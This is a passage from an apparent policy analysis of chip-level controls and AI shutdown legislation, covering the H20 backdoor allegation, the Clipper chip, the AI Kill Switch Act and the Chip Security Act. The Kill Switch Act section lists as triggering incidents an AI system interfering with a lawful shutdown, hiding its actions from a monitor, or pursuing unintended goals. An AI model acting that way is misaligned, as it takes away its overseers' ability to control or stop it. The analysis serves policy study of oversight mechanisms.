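China objects that the switch might already exist. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. Nvidia denied the allegation, and no public evidence of a backdoor appears to have emerged. The suspicion was still understandable, because two months earlier members of Congress had introduced a bill to track exported chips. A government that puts a rival's chips in its banks and laboratories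 has to consider what the rival might do with them in a war, and American officials would surely worry about accelerators that Beijing could switch off.

In July 2026 Beijing also denounced plans to add three chip measures to the American defence bill, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

The H20 dispute supports Nvidia's argument that even talk of backdoors damages trust. It also shows that a denial has limited value when the customer cannot check it. A documented mechanism that Chinese engineers had helped to design and audit might worry the Chinese government less than a promise that no mechanism exists.

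### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip contained a secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy of that key. Investigators with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves and decrypt the call. Few people bought devices containing the chip, and the government abandoned the scheme within a few years.

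The best-known flaw let users encrypt calls without giving the government access. Before a call, the chip sent a block of data that investigators would need to find the right key. The receiving chip accepted the block if a 16-bit checksum was correct. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze, then at AT&T, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed. With only 65,536 possible checksums, this took about 42 minutes on average. A licence with a 128-bit nonce and a digital signature would be far harder to forge by guessing.

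| | Clipper chip | Petrie's main security block | flexHEG guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret on the chip | Yes, and the government had a copy | None | Yes, but no outsider needs a copy |
| Access to the user's data | The government could decrypt calls | None | The device can read the data it checks |
| What someone could do with the controllers' keys | Decrypt calls they had intercepted | License any chip that accepts the keys | Install new rules, with keys from enough signers |
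| What happens if the controllers stop cooperating | Calls still work | The chip stops | Depends on whether the rules require a licence |

On privacy, the comparison therefore fits Petrie's blocks poorly. Someone who stole the signing key could unlock smuggled chips, but could not use it to read a model or its training data. The comparison fits a guarantee processor better, because a corrupt quorum might approve rules that made the processor copy out the data it was supposed to protect. Outsiders could look for such rules if every update had to be public.

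A licensed chip could be less reliable than a Clipper telephone. An authoriser could stop a licensed accelerator from working just by closing its office, whereas the government had no way to stop a Clipper telephone. Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure therefore applies even to a design that stores no secret and reads no data.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Neither of the two main American bills would require a switch in the chip. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, is about stopping models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, according to the U.S. Congress record. Lieu's own copy of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), dated ten days earlier, gives the details.

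The bill covers companies that run an AI system, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing power used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At an illustrative $2 an hour for an H100, $100 million would buy 50 million hours, or 10,000 chips running for about seven months.

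These definitions would seem to exclude a model that a laboratory used only internally, as well as a new company's first product. But the Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year afterwards, so the department might be able to close such gaps.

Under the bill, covered companies would have to be able to stop the system from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. Software could do all of this, and the bill neither requires special hardware nor sets a standard for resisting tampering. A power cut-off could shut the whole system down, but a destructive one might break the law, because a company that receives a shutdown order would have to preserve the model's files and monitoring data.

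The secretary of homeland security would give the order through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, in consultation with the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, so a prediction alone would not be enough. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and cases where a system hides its actions from a monitor or pursues a goal its developer did not intend.

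A company that thought the order was a mistake would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as rejected. The order would stay in force in the meantime, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the department ruled on it. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. These limits on the government are much stronger than anything in the technical designs, but they take time that an emergency might not allow.

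Most violations would carry a fine of up to $2 million a day, but the maximum would be $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order or failing in related duties. The larger fine would ruin a company with $500 million in annual revenue, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $137 million a day and might lose more by obeying the order than by paying the fine. The attorney general could ask a court to compel such a company to obey, which would probably be a greater threat than the fine.

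Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argue that no law currently guarantees the largest developers can shut down their systems. One supporter also expects developers with good controls to release products faster and win customers from rivals that lack such controls. PolicyRisk, a site that follows legislation, lists at least 11 cosponsors of the bill from both parties by 5 October and no recorded votes.

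### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which is meant to detect smuggling, has come much closer to becoming law. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records a 42 to 0 committee vote in its favour. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) endorsed it as a way to make export controls more effective and keep advanced American chips from China.

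On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote that week. The Chip Security Act is one of three export-control bills in the package. The Business Times attributes the growth in support to a hearing at which lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of chips to China. As of 9 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill.

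The clearest account of what the Act would do is in the version that its sponsor offered as an addition to the defence bill in June, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Negotiators may have changed some details since. It defines a chip security mechanism as a physical security mechanism or one that works through software, firmware or hardware. Four kinds would qualify:

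- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic confirmation by a reliable company, usually American, that it still has all its chips
- a location check that exchanges signals with a trusted server
- anything else that the secretary of commerce considers good enough evidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination

The amendment calls the second kind "attestations", but they are statements by a company and need not involve the signed digital evidence that a chip produces. The third kind relies on signal speed. If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most about 1,000 km away by optical fibre. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is farther away, since the network may be busy.

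An earlier draft gave only the general definition. The longer definition makes clear that a company might comply without changing its chips. The amendment also states that it does not direct the secretary to require anything that might hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The amendment also does not direct the secretary to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. These provisions do not forbid such measures, and the secretary would keep any powers that other laws provide.

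If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the June deadlines would fall as follows.

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes rules | September 2027 |
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | December 2027 |
| Commerce completes its first review of stronger mechanisms | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require mechanisms from that review | December 2030 |

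Commerce would repeat the review each year until 2031, so a requirement based on the last one could come as late as 2033. Each review would have to estimate the cost of defeating a mechanism at scale. This is the right measure because a $5 attack that works on every chip matters more than a million-dollar attack on one. The secretary could waive the rules if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and conflicted with national security, but only if other export powers had failed to deal with foreign chips outside the rules.

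*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the Act's long deadlines and its use of the word "periodic", which would allow inspections on predictable dates. Rehman has no legal training. The paper discusses the March version, but the June amendment keeps the word "periodic". Commerce could still make inspections unpredictable by choosing random dates, since the text does not require regular intervals.

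The most useful part for other safeguards may be that the secretary could keep a list of exported chips, with the location and current user of each. FlexHEG's inspectors would need such a list, but this one would omit chips that had never left the United States.

### What Nvidia reportedly called feasible

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions "yeah, of course we can do this" but had never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

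The only source for the quotation is Foster's recollection, but Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it more believable. The two positions also overlap less than they seem to, because a company can be sure it can write software to report a chip's location without knowing whether that software will withstand smugglers on hundreds of thousands of chips. Foster's account is therefore weak evidence about whether Nvidia could build a licence check that survives physical attack.

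Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in Congress in the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. This would be much closer to the switch that Nvidia rejects than anything in the two current bills.

### How long new hardware would take

A law passed in 2027 cannot put new circuits into a chip made in 2026. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for protected chips to displace older ones in frontier work has to cover both development and replacement. For a rough split, Petrie's earlier paper gives two to four years for developing a hardware version of offline licensing. Subtracting these figures gives

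3.7 − 2 = 1.7 years and 7.9 − 4 = 3.9 years

for manufacturing the chips and replacing the old ones. This combines estimates for two different designs, so it is only a guide.

Replacement can be that quick because the world's computing capacity is growing so fast. If total capacity multiplies by *g* each year, and every new chip has the safeguard, then after *t* years the old chips provide a share of

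*g*⁻ᵗ

of the total, assuming that none of them retire.

| Yearly growth in capacity | Old chips' share after 1.7 years | After 3.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 50% | 21% |
| 2 times | 31% | 7% |
| 3 times | 15% | 1% |

The calculation is very sensitive to makers who don't take part. If they supplied 10% of new capacity, the unprotected share would never fall below 10%, no matter how long the others waited. China has its own chipmakers, so an American rule alone could not cover every maker.

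If development began in January 2027, protected chips would displace older ones between late 2030 and late 2034. If chipmakers instead waited until the end of 2030, the latest date for a requirement from the Chip Security Act's first review, protected chips would not displace older ones until between 2034 and 2038. Governments that might want the hardware later could avoid this four-year delay by paying for development before deciding whether to require it.

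Retrofits would be much faster. Petrie thought a firmware licence could be in use within a year, 2.7 to 6.9 years sooner than new circuits. It would protect less well against physical attack and would work only on chips whose owners installed it, which smugglers would not do. An interlock in a network card would also avoid redesigning the accelerator, though someone would have to fit a card to every server. Power cut-offs and supply-current sensors need no change to the chips.

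### The chips already in use

If 5% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips failed permanently each year, about 15.6 million would still work after five years, even if their share of capacity had fallen to 7%. They would use more electricity than newer chips for the same task, which matters to a business but perhaps not to a government with a secret project.

At least hundreds of thousands of these chips have no known owner, and a switch in new chips would not affect any of them. Two hundred thousand chips would be enough for 20 clusters of 10,000. If they ran at the H100's top speed, each cluster could do 10²⁶ operations in about four months with 16-bit arithmetic, or about two months with eight-bit arithmetic.

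The Chip Security Act would not apply to much of this stock. Its June text applies the main requirement when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so a chip already in a foreign data centre would need no mechanism as long as it stayed with the same user. The long warning period also encourages stockpiling, because buyers who wanted chips without a mechanism would have up to a year to import them, and those chips might become more valuable once the rule took effect.

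Governments could buy back old chips and destroy them. At an illustrative $10,000 each, buying all 20.2 million would cost $202 billion, and the owners with the most to hide would be the least likely to sell. A cheaper option would be to register the chips in known data centres and monitor the buildings with seals, current sensors and network traffic records. Inspectors could then focus on finding the rest, starting with sales records and sites with unexplained electricity use.
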